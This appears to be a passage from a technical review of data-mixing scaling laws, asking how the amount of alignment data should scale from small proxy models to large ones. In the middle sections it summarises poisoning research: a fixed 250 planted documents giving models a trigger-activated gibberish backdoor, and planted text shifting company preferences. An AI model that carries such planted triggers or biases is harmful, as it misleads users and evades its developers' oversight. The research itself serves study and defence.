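
Several groups have found that the best mixture changes with scale. Kang, Sun and colleagues argued this in AutoScale (2024), which Ye and colleagues cite as evidence that the ranking of mixtures depends on model size and training length. AutoScale fits the best proportions on small runs, then extrapolates those proportions along an exponential curve. Newer laws have largely replaced this extrapolation with a single formula that includes both mixture and scale.

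Shukor and colleagues saw a similar shift in models trained on text and images. Their joint law predicted that the best mixture would have more plain text for larger models, and fewer documents that combine text and images for longer training runs. But models trained on the additive law's fixed mixture did about as well as those with a separate mixture for each size, which can happen if the loss is flat near its minimum.

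Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) explain why the best mixture might change with model size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, they treat training as a competition between data sources for a model's limited capacity. They trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge, then divided the gain from the smallest to the largest model by the gain from the smallest to the middle one. The ratio was about 2.4 for mathematics and 4.3 for knowledge, so a much larger share of the gain in knowledge came from the last increase in size. Their law, CAMEL, increases knowledge's share of the mixture as models grow and reduces the shares of mathematics and code.

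They fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active, and applied it to one with 55 billion, 1.2 billion of them active. In each case, they varied the mixture only in the last 20 billion tokens, after ordinary pretraining. This makes it the closest of these experiments to alignment midtraining. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the results were:

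| Method for choosing the mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best of many hand-designed mixtures tried on the large model | 49.6% |
| Best mixture from small models, used unchanged | 51.4% |
| Law of Ye and colleagues | 51.9% |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 52.6% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% |

The lead over hand design is substantial, but the lead over the law of Shukor and colleagues is small and comes almost entirely from a single coding test. The order of the last two could easily be chance, given the noise that Magnusson and colleagues measured between training runs. The comparison supports using some forecast of scale, but the second method also chooses the mixture with a different algorithm, so not all of its deficit is due to ignoring model size.

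Li, Gu and Zhang also tested how to divide a fixed budget among proxy runs. Their predictions were most accurate when they did most of the runs at the smallest and largest proxy sizes. The usual practice is to spread the runs evenly across sizes.

### A law that separates fraction and dose

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, also start from competition for capacity. They assume that sources share basic skills, such as grammar, but that each also has rare, specialised skills of its own. A model has room for a limited number of skills and first learns those that reduce its training loss the most. Raising a source's share makes its specialised skills reduce the loss more, so the model learns them in place of other sources' specialised skills.

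On its own, this idea leads to a wrong conclusion: the best training mixture would always have the same proportions as the target text. They therefore add a second effect, which is that a model learns a skill imprecisely if it has seen few examples of it. In simplified form, their law is

L_i = c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i (D r_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

Here x_i is the number of skills from source i that the model has room for, which depends on the model's size and on all the shares. D r_i is the total number of tokens from that source, which for alignment data is the dose. The fraction r_i and the dose D r_i therefore enter the law separately, the fraction through competition for capacity and the dose through the number of examples.

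If this holds for alignment data, the two plans from the table of 1B, 7B and 70B models would fail in different ways. With a fixed dose, the number of examples would stay the same, but the alignment data would compete less well for capacity as its fraction of the data shrank, although a larger model would also have more capacity. With a fixed fraction, the number of examples would grow with the run.

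The evidence for this law is good but covers a modest range of model sizes. Dai and Zheng fitted it to 200M models and predicted the best mixture of four sources for a 700M model. The adjusted mixture gave a lower loss than both the unadjusted mixture and the additive law's mixture. In a second test, from 122M to 1B parameters, the adjusted mixture again beat the unadjusted one and matched the mixture from an additive law fitted partly to runs at the target size.

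They also compared the laws on 64 models of 1 billion parameters that the RegMix team had trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. This comparison tests how well the laws predict results for new mixtures at one model size, but not how well they extrapolate to larger models.

| Law | Coefficients for 17 sources | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ye and colleagues) | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |
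| RegMix | 289 | 6.48% | 0.136 |
| BiMix | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| Additive (Shukor and colleagues) | 595 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Dai and Zheng | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |

The exponential law comes last on relative error but third on absolute error, close to the additive law. Relative error counts a miss more heavily when the loss is low, so the exponential law probably did badly on one or two sources with low loss. The law of Dai and Zheng is the most accurate on both measures and needs far fewer coefficients than the additive law.

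### Does a good fit lead to a better mixture?

A mixture scaling law can fit the data well without reliably leading to a better mixture. Aioli, a 2025 comparison of mixing methods, found a mean R-squared of 0.991 for the log-linear form, which Ye and colleagues' law uses. But *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Aioli found no existing method that consistently beat uniform sampling, which gives every source the same share.

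*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* attributes this to formulas that leave out interactions between sources. That explanation is hard to reconcile with such a close fit. The exponential law also includes interactions, because the exponential of a sum is a product, so the effect of one source depends on the shares of the others. More likely, the methods estimate their coefficients too roughly to find a minimum as flat as the one in the worked example.

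Aioli appeared before the laws of Shukor and colleagues, whose mixtures beat uniform sampling at 7 billion parameters. Dai and Zheng also compared their mixtures with uniform sampling and beat it each time. The newer laws therefore seem to be better at choosing mixtures, but uniform sampling requires no planning, and any forecast ought to be compared with an equally simple baseline.

### What carries over to alignment data?

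Alignment data typically makes up 0.1% to 1% of the text in a training stage or a whole run, a far smaller share than most data sources have in these studies.

| Study | Models fitted | Largest model tested | Smallest nonzero share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 70M to 410M | 1B | 25% with two sources, 12.5% with three |
| Ge and colleagues | 280M | 1B | 0.07% |
| Shukor and colleagues | 412M to 1.4B | 7B | 10% |
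| Li, Gu and Zhang | up to 7B (150M active) | 55B (1.2B active) | 20% below each source's usual share |
| Dai and Zheng | 122M and 200M | 1B | not stated |

Some of the chosen mixtures went below these shares. The best mixture that Ye and colleagues found for their 1B model had 1.56% Wikipedia. For OpenHermes, the law of Shukor and colleagues put the best Wikipedia share at zero, and they raised it to 1% by hand. That model did well overall, but they didn't separately measure the effect of Wikipedia at that share, so the model's success doesn't show that the law was right about Wikipedia.

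Loss at small shares is hard to predict because curves that agree on the tested mixtures can differ widely outside them. In the worked example, the exponential curve had c = 1, k = 2 and t = −2.04. A power curve like the one in BiMix, drawn through the points at 25% and 75% code, gives nearly the same loss as the exponential at 50%. The table compares the two curves at smaller shares.

| Share of code | Loss on the exponential curve | Loss on the power curve |
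|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 2.63 | 3.15 |
| 1% | 2.96 | 7.74 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 19.0 |
| 0% | 3.00 | infinite |

Neither column is believable for the smallest shares of code. At 0.1%, the power curve gives an impossible loss, higher than the roughly 10.8 of a model that picks at random among 50,000 tokens. The exponential curve is nearly straight at small shares, so the first 1% of code removes only 2% of the removable loss. If alignment data behaved like that, adding 1% of it would be almost pointless, but Tice and colleagues found that about that fraction raised aligned choices by 36 points. Part of the problem is that loss and aligned choices are different measurements.

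Only BiMix has reported data in the right range, with shares from 0.07% to 73%. The data come from six mixtures per corpus, and all the shares changed at once, so no small source was raised step by step while the others stayed in proportion. A power law is also undefined when the share is zero, so Dai and Zheng had to leave out observations with a share of zero when they fitted laws of this type. For alignment data, those observations are the control runs, which a law must predict in order to predict uplift.

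The additive law handles small shares better. It stays finite when a source's share is zero, as long as the other sources contribute to the loss in question. If γ for a source is 0.5, a share of 1% gives 10% of that source's full contribution to the sum in the mixture term, so the law can describe a steep early gain. But estimating γ requires runs with small shares. Fitting it to mixtures with at least 10% of every source, as Shukor and colleagues did, leaves it almost unconstrained at the small shares that matter here.

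All these laws are also smooth curves, so they would miss a threshold below which a model learns almost nothing from a source. Shukor and colleagues assume that no text repeats, which is unrealistic for scarce alignment documents. Two 2026 papers, *Repetition Mismatch* and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, address repetition. The laws predict loss on held-out text, which may not reflect how a model behaves.

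The laws may be more useful for forecasting how much alignment data raises the loss on other text than for forecasting how much it improves alignment. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70M model on mixtures of its original corpus and Python code. From four mixtures, they predicted how much code they could add without raising the loss on the original corpus, and a run at that share confirmed the prediction. A developer could do the same with alignment documents and replay data in midtraining. If alignment documents make up a fraction of 1% of the mixture, the rise in loss is likely to be small. In the worked example, going from no code to 1% code raises the loss on web text by less than 0.001.

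To forecast the benefit of alignment data, proxy runs would have to include a control with none and several small fractions, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, at more than one model size. With ordinary sources, 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit. Alignment data may need more runs, because noise between runs can easily hide the effect of a small fraction on the loss.

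## Does a larger model need a fixed share or a fixed number of documents?

The smooth mixture laws don't settle whether a larger model needs the same fraction of alignment data as a small one or only the same number of documents. Two experiments with other kinds of text support different answers. In one, a fixed number of documents had the same effect on models of very different sizes, even though they made up a tiny fraction of the largest models' data. In the other, models learned nothing from a source until its fraction of the data passed a threshold, no matter how long they trained. The results probably differ because the documents in the first experiment all taught one thing, while those in the second taught more than a million separate things.

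### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to teach a model one narrow behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

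Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. This share fell more than 20-fold while the effect stayed about the same.

However, three doses give only a rough estimate of the number of documents needed. It lies between 100 and 250, so it could have changed by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, the number could therefore grow with up to about the 0.3 power of model size. A fixed fraction would mean a power of 1, which the results clearly rule out. The runs with 500 documents also make a strong trend unlikely, because models of all sizes picked up the behaviour after a similar number of documents.

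At a given model size, a fourfold change in the amount of ordinary text made little difference. Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the fraction of planted text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of planted examples. The starting point, whether about a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through pretraining, also made no difference, provided they kept the learning rate the same.

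The learning rate did affect how many examples were needed. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning-rate setting 16-fold. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so even a fixed number of documents may need some adjustment.

### A threshold for learning facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from a fact-rich source mixed into web text. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They tested a model by giving it the start of a sentence about a person and checking whether it completed the fact exactly.

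They trained 70M-parameter models on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. The table shows the average accuracy over three seeds. Guessing gives about 0.4%.

| Fraction of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The fraction at which learning begins is called the critical mixing ratio, and here it was about 0.3. Gu and colleagues also trained 410M models on four times as many biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a fraction of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. The jump also appeared in the loss, so the strict scoring didn't cause it.

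Training for longer didn't help below the threshold. The researchers trained a 70M model at a fraction of 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long as before. By the end, each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training, and the model's accuracy was still near zero.

One of their checks on training settings also separates the fraction of biography data from the dose. They trained 70M models at three fractions and adjusted the length of each run so that every model saw the same number of biography tokens.

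| Fraction | Total tokens | Dose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 billion | 12.8 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | 12.8 billion | 39.7% |
| 0.8 | 16 billion | 12.8 billion | 87.1% |

Accuracy ranges from chance to 87%, even though the dose and the repetition count are the same in every row. Accuracy on these biographies depended on the fraction, unlike the planted behaviour, which depended on the dose.

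The threshold also appeared in larger models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, although these trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, far less than normal for their size.

### Why a model ignores a source below the threshold

Like Dai and Zheng, Gu and colleagues explain their results by competition for a model's limited capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) estimates that capacity at about 2.2 bits per parameter, including the parameters that represent individual tokens. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

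The 70M model had enough capacity for the biographies. The five facts about each person take about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies need roughly 15 million bits, about a tenth of what the model could store. It didn't learn them because using the same capacity for web text reduced its training loss more.

We can derive the threshold by comparing the two returns:

1. **Facts.** Let r be the fraction of the source and p the probability that a given fact comes up at any point in that source. Storing one bit of the fact saves one bit of loss each time it comes up, so the average saving is r p.
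2. **Web text.** Its loss follows a scaling law, c + A M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity and the other letters are constants. One more bit of capacity lowers this loss by αA M^(−α−1). Web text makes up 1 − r of the corpus, so the saving is (1 − r) αA M^(−α−1).
3. **Comparison.** The model learns the facts only if r p is larger than (1 − r) αA M^(−α−1).

At the threshold the two savings are equal, which gives

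r/(1 − r) = αA / (p M^(α+1))

When r is small, the left side is approximately r, so the critical mixing ratio falls with model size as a power law, 1/M^(α+1). It falls because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so devoting a little more capacity to that text improves its predictions less.

The number of facts matters as well. If a source contains S equally common facts, p is proportional to 1/S, so twice as many facts need about twice the fraction. Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding biographies at random while keeping the fraction at 0.2. These are the results for their 410M model:

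| Biographies kept | Accuracy | Equivalent number of biographies learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.4% | none |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | under 10,000 |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | 287,000 |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 240,000 |
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 75,000 |

Discarding 44% of the data took the model from learning nothing to learning 287,000 biographies' worth of facts. The cutoff also fits the formula. At a fraction of 0.2, it lies between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies, which implies a critical mixing ratio of about 0.3 for the full 1.28 million, roughly where the 410M models started to learn. The theory doesn't explain why accuracy was lower with 320,000 biographies than with 720,000, even though each fact appeared more often in the smaller set.

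The last row also shows how a proxy run can mislead. With the same 320,000 biographies at the same fraction, the 70M model scored no better than chance, while the 410M model learned almost a quarter of the facts. A developer who relied on the 70M run would have wrongly concluded that the biographies were useless.

The jump is sharp because all the biographies are equally common, so they cross the threshold together. In a more varied source, different facts would cross it at different fractions, and the average score could rise smoothly. So even if alignment data produced a gradual curve, individual lessons could still have thresholds.

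### How quickly the threshold falls

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more common than others and mixed them into web text at a fraction of 0.01. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold frequency was inversely proportional to the 1.152 power of model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. Their fit to the loss on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, fairly close to the measured value for such a simple theory.

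They found the same direction of change for real facts in three families of open models: Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Larger models in each family generally knew facts about more obscure subjects, with obscurity measured by Wikipedia page views. The slope of this relationship varied between families, which differ in architecture and training data.

However, the first experiment suggests a weaker effect of model size. From the 70M to the 410M models, the number of parameters rose 5.9-fold and the number of biographies fourfold. With an exponent of 1.152, the critical mixing ratio should have fallen to between 0.15 and 0.18, but it was between 0.3 and 0.4. Those figures imply an exponent of only about 0.4 to 0.8. The 410M model had seen each biography a quarter as often, but training it four times as long at a fraction of 0.2 didn't help.

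This comparison uses only two model sizes, so the fitted exponent is probably the better estimate. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the larger model needs fewer total tokens from the source if the true exponent is above 1, and more if it is below 1.

### How both results can be true

The 250 planted documents all repeat the same association. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, and learning where one person was born doesn't help a model learn anyone else's birthplace. A source can therefore take up a large fraction of the corpus even if each of its facts is rare.

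At the threshold for the 70M models, each biography appeared about once every 100 million tokens. In the 13B model's training text, a planted document appeared only about once every billion tokens. But the 13B model has almost 200 times as many parameters, and the fitted exponent would put its threshold at roughly once every 40 billion tokens. Even with an exponent of 0.5, the planted documents would be common enough to pass the threshold.

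This suggests that the capacity threshold did not limit learning of the planted behaviour. The models needed enough examples to learn it, and that number hardly changed with size. A model would then learn something from its training data only if the data contained enough examples in total, at a high enough frequency for the lesson to be worth the capacity. Neither group tested this combined account, and it relies on extrapolating the threshold a long way, from 70M to 13B parameters.

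If the account is right, a fixed number of examples should keep working as long as model size and training data grow together. The examples' frequency falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but the threshold frequency falls slightly faster. Larger models also learn faster from each example. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models memorise a given sequence earlier in training, even when the training data has no statistical structure.

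The problem comes when developers train a model of the same size on much more text, because the examples become rarer but the threshold stays the same. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained 1B and 8B models on each. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised it less well, although the amount inserted was the same.

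Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution when they varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold. But their documents gave the model at least 250 examples of one behaviour, while Wei and colleagues inserted many unrelated items and repeated each at most 256 times. Wei and colleagues also trained their 1B model on up to about 500 tokens per parameter, compared with a maximum of 40 for Souly and colleagues' models. Many current models are trained on even more tokens per parameter, so it is riskier to assume that a fixed number of documents is enough for them.

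These studies support forecasts of averages better than forecasts of individual items. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models factual recall as a function of both model size and how often a topic comes up. But according to *Position* (2026), using smaller models to predict which sequences a large one will memorise is an open problem. A developer may be able to forecast how much of a specification a large model will learn without knowing which rules it will miss.

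### A preference instead of a trigger

Alignment data is usually meant to change what a model tends to choose, not to teach it a trigger or a list of facts. The closest evidence comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). They added text that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to answers favouring that company. The added text came from 40 short question-and-answer pairs, and the test used 20 others.

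They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with the added text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. Because the larger models trained on more tokens, some of them received almost the same dose of added text as a smaller model with ten times the fraction. The table compares these pairs of models. The shift is the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, measured before post-training and averaged over three pairs of companies.

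| Approximate dose | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 million tokens | 65M at 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.56 million | 150M at 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65M at 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150M at 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | 18.7 |

Except in the second row, models given the same dose shifted by nearly the same amount, even though the fraction differed tenfold. At a fixed fraction of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Dose therefore predicts the effect on this preference much better than fraction does.

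At 0.1%, however, the effect had levelled off, and the added text shifted models of every size by about 20 points. The 1.3B model got almost the full shift from a tenth as much text. A developer who tested only 0.1% might wrongly conclude that larger models need the same fraction. Developers could easily make the same mistake if their proxy runs use generous amounts of alignment data.

### Which case does alignment data resemble?

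Nobody has tested this directly, so the answer is an inference. Alignment data that teaches a general disposition probably behaves more like the planted documents or the company preference, while data that teaches many specific rules probably behaves more like the biographies.

Tice and colleagues' results support the first half of this. Their aligned documents helped almost as much on questions without matching documents as on questions with them, so the model seems to have learned a lesson that the documents share, with each document counting as another example of it.

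A shared lesson can need far less text than a collection of facts. Gu and colleagues trained 70M models to find the largest number in a list of 30. One model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01% of its training text. The biographies had needed about 30%. The number task still had a threshold, so a model can fail to learn a shared lesson if the fraction or the model is too small. That might explain why one 4B model did not respond to alignment midtraining, though a single failure could have many causes.

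Specifications are a harder case, because some of their rules are unrelated to each other. Adding rules without adding text makes each rule rarer. In the biography experiment, making each fact rarer reduced the share of facts a model learned from 40% to almost none. A developer with a long specification might therefore do better to cover fewer rules more often, at least in a small model.

More concise documents could also help. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410M model on a mixture with 10% real Wikipedia biographies, then added short entries that listed only name, birth date and occupation, without raising the overall fraction above 10%. The model learned about four times as many facts when the entries amounted to 10% of the original biographies' tokens, and about 20 times as many at 30%. This fits the weak results Tice and colleagues got from fiction.

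There is also a good argument for a fixed fraction, even for general dispositions. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text contradicts the planted documents. But web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly, and a larger corpus contains more of them. If the model's behaviour depends on the balance between good and bad examples, the amount of alignment data has to grow with the corpus. Tice and colleagues also got better results when they removed AI-related text, so this competition seems to matter. The company preference probably had some competition from web text too and still followed the dose, but comparisons of two manufacturers are probably much rarer than stories about dangerous AI.

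### From 1B to 70B

In the earlier example, a 1B proxy needs 1% alignment data, or 200 million of its 20 billion tokens. If the threshold falls, there is a third way to apply that result to a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table also covers a 70B model trained ten times as long.

| Assumption | Dose for 1.4 trillion tokens | Dose for 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
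| Fixed fraction | 14 billion | 140 billion |
| Falling threshold | 0.1 billion | 1 billion |

In the last row, the critical mixing ratio is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. For a model 70 times the size of the proxy, the ratio therefore falls by a factor of about 134, from 1% to 0.0075%, which is about 105 million tokens out of 1.4 trillion. This assumes that 1% was exactly the threshold for the proxy and that the larger model has the same set of lessons to learn. If it had ten times as many lessons, each equally common, it would need about ten times as many tokens.

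The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent is 0.4 to 0.8, as the comparison of 70M and 410M models implies, the 70B model would need 0.5 to 2.6 billion tokens in the shorter run, not 0.1 billion.

If a lesson needs both enough examples and a high enough frequency, the developer should use the larger of the two doses. With the fitted exponent, the larger dose is 0.2 billion tokens for the shorter run, where the number of examples is the limit, and about 1 billion for the longer run, where frequency is the limit. Both are far below the 14 or 140 billion tokens that a fixed fraction would require. But if competition from other text about AI decides the outcome, the fixed fraction may still be closest to the dose needed.

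A developer could test this by repeating the equal-dose comparison with alignment data. A 1B model trained on 20 billion tokens with 1% alignment data gets the same dose as one trained on 200 billion tokens with 0.1%. If their uplifts are about equal, uplift at that size depends on the dose rather than the fraction. If the longer run shows much less uplift, the fraction matters too. The two runs and a control for each would together take less than 0.5% of the compute of the shorter 70B run.

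## How does repeating scarce data distort a small-run forecast?

The estimates for a 70B model assumed that the developer has as many alignment documents as the plan requires. If good documents are scarce, a longer run has to repeat them more often. A short proxy run may then measure the effect of one or two passes through the documents, while the large run makes dozens.

### One fraction, different numbers of passes

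Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues study this problem in *Repetition Mismatch*. They start from an identity:

r = f T / n

Here r is the repetition count, f is the fraction of training tokens drawn from the scarce source, T is the total number of training tokens and n is the number of distinct tokens in the scarce source. Suppose a developer has 100 million distinct alignment tokens and keeps alignment data at 1% of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 1B model takes 2 passes over the alignment data, a 7B model takes 14 and a 70B model takes 140.

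A shorter run on the whole corpus makes fewer passes over it. If the developer shortens the run and shrinks the corpus by the same factor, r stays the same. The table shows this for the 7B model and a proxy run with a sixteenth of the tokens.

| Run | Total tokens | Distinct alignment tokens | Dose at 1% | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 140 billion | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 |
| Proxy, whole corpus | 8.75 billion | 100 million | 87.5 million | 0.9 |
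| Proxy, reduced corpus | 8.75 billion | 6.25 million | 87.5 million | 14 |

The reduced corpus matches the full run's fraction and repetition count, but the dose and the number of distinct documents are both 16 times too small. If alignment data works like the 250 planted documents, where the number of examples determined the outcome, a proxy run with the right number of passes could still show too little uplift.

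### How well does the correction work?

Zhou and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on web text mixed with a scarce source of about 120 million tokens. The source was either WikiText, a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles, or PubMed abstracts. They looked for the fraction with the lowest loss on held-out text from the scarce source, in runs of up to 3.8 billion tokens. These are the results for the 1.17B model and WikiText:

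| Training tokens | Best fraction, whole corpus | Best fraction, reduced corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

In the shortest run with the whole corpus, training on pure WikiText worked best because it took only two passes over the data. In the full run, it would have taken 32. A developer who used the same fraction of WikiText in the full run would miss the best fraction by 85 percentage points, compared with 10 points if the short run used a reduced corpus. On PubMed, the error was 70 points with the whole corpus and 15 with the reduced one.

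This is a large improvement, but the forecast of 5% is still only a third of the best fraction, 15%. The researchers also varied the fraction in steps of 5 percentage points, which is too coarse for alignment data that may make up 1% of a run or less.

The correction made the forecast worse for the 30M model. With one short run length, the forecast missed the best WikiText fraction by 55 points with the correction and by 25 without it. The small model did best with about 24 passes over the corpus in the full run, and a sixteenth of the corpus gave it too little distinct text to learn from. Small alignment corpora could have the same problem.

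Developers can also do without the correction if they test several run lengths and extrapolate the best repetition count. For the 1.17B model on WikiText, that count rose only from 2 to about 5 as the run grew 16-fold, so it was far more stable than the best fraction. Zhou and colleagues fitted a line to the counts and got these errors:

| Run lengths tested | Tokens used, relative to the full run | Error, whole corpus | Error, reduced corpus |
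|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 85 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 44% | 5 points | 22 points |
| 4 | 94% | 1 point | 11 points |

The token figures count one run at each length, so testing several fractions multiplies the total. The ordinary method with two lengths was about as accurate as the correction was with one length, so the correction saved about two thirds of the tokens. With four lengths, the ordinary method was clearly more accurate than the correction on WikiText and about as accurate on PubMed, but the tests used almost as many tokens as the full run.

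When the mixture combined WikiText, PubMed and web text, runs of one length were no longer enough for an accurate forecast, even with the correction. At 757 million parameters, the forecast from one length put the best web share at 85% when it was 65%, while the forecast from two lengths was right. A developer dividing a budget between, say, stories and refusal dialogues would probably need runs of more than one length too.

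The biggest limitation is that every forecast used the same model size for the short runs and the full run, so the experiment doesn't test whether results from a small model can predict those of a larger one. In the full WikiText runs, the best fraction was 75% for the 30M model, 35% for the 124M model and 15% for the 1.17B model. Even a perfect forecast for the 124M model would have been 20 percentage points too high for the 1.17B model.

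Those differences don't isolate the effect of model size either. All the full runs used about the same number of tokens, so the 30M model got about 125 tokens per parameter and the 1.17B model about 3. Most results also come from single runs, although the loss varied very little across three seeds in the ten settings that were repeated.

### How many passes are useful?

The usual rule of thumb comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who trained on a single corpus and repeated all of it. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, they found that about four passes were nearly as good as new data, and that gains continued to roughly 16 passes and ended at about 40.

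Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple found that a scarce source tolerates more repetition when it is mixed with plenty of fresh text. They did more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, using German, mathematics and other scarce sources. The best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15 to 20. They attribute this to the fresh text, which they say keeps the model from overfitting, or learning the details of the repeated documents and getting worse at predicting new text of the same kind.

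Their scaling law gives each further pass less value. In the notation used here, n distinct tokens repeated r times count as

n_eff = n [1 + k (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

where k is a fitted constant. The first few passes count almost fully, and the total can never exceed n(1 + k). If k were 10, for example, 2 passes over the 100-million-token alignment corpus would be worth 195 million distinct tokens, 14 passes would be worth 830 million, and 140 passes would be worth 1.1 billion. The 70B model's dose of 14 billion tokens would then be worth less than a tenth of its nominal size.

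The law adds this effective amount to the ordinary text and predicts the loss on the scarce source:

L = E + C/N^β + B N^δ / D_eff^α + γ f, with D_eff = (1 − f) T + τ n_eff

N is model size, τ is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The factor N^δ makes a shortage of data hurt larger models more, and γ f is a penalty for a high fraction.

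The law predicts later training well at a fixed model size. When Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of training, its weighted R-squared on the second half was 0.95 for German and 0.88 for mathematics. When they fitted it to smaller models and tested it on the largest, R-squared fell to 0.65 and 0.73. A law that ignored repetition reached 0.59 and 0.71 on the same test, so modelling repetition helped only slightly with forecasting larger models, the task that matters most here.

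A developer also can't rely on the formula to predict whether extending a run will cause overfitting. If the fraction stays fixed while the run gets longer, D_eff always grows, so the predicted loss always falls. In the actual runs, the loss rose again after too many passes over the data.

Relaxing the quality standard can be better than repeating the best documents. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web corpus, about 26 million tokens, with the larger set ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger one. For alignment data, this suggests keeping documents that are merely good if the alternative is repeating a few excellent ones dozens of times.

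### Does the best number of passes change with model size?

The distortion depends mainly on whether the scarce corpus grows with the model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) fixed the scarce corpus at 100 million tokens and repeated it to fill 80% of the training text. On PubMed, the best of the tested repetition counts fell from 48 for a 35M model to 16 for an 80M model and 8 for a 520M model. Training the 520M model with 16 passes, the best count for the 80M model, gave a loss of 3.19, compared with 2.34 for 8 passes. More passes also meant a longer run with more web text, so repetition wasn't the only thing that changed.

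They then used the loss curves of three small models to choose three candidate counts for the 520M model. The shortlist contained the best tested count on both PubMed and a corpus of court cases. However, a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes did equally well on both, so these results don't show that the extrapolation was necessary.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested both a fixed amount of distinct data and an amount that grows with the model, mostly by repeating an entire corpus. With 1 billion distinct tokens for every model, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When each model had 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed at about 4 on web text from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

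They explain this with one quantity:

z = (r − 1) N / n

The ratio z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. The extra loss from repeating data, compared with using the same number of fresh tokens, grew roughly in proportion to z. At the same number of passes, a larger model trained on the same corpus has a higher z, so it should make fewer passes. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, z hardly changes.

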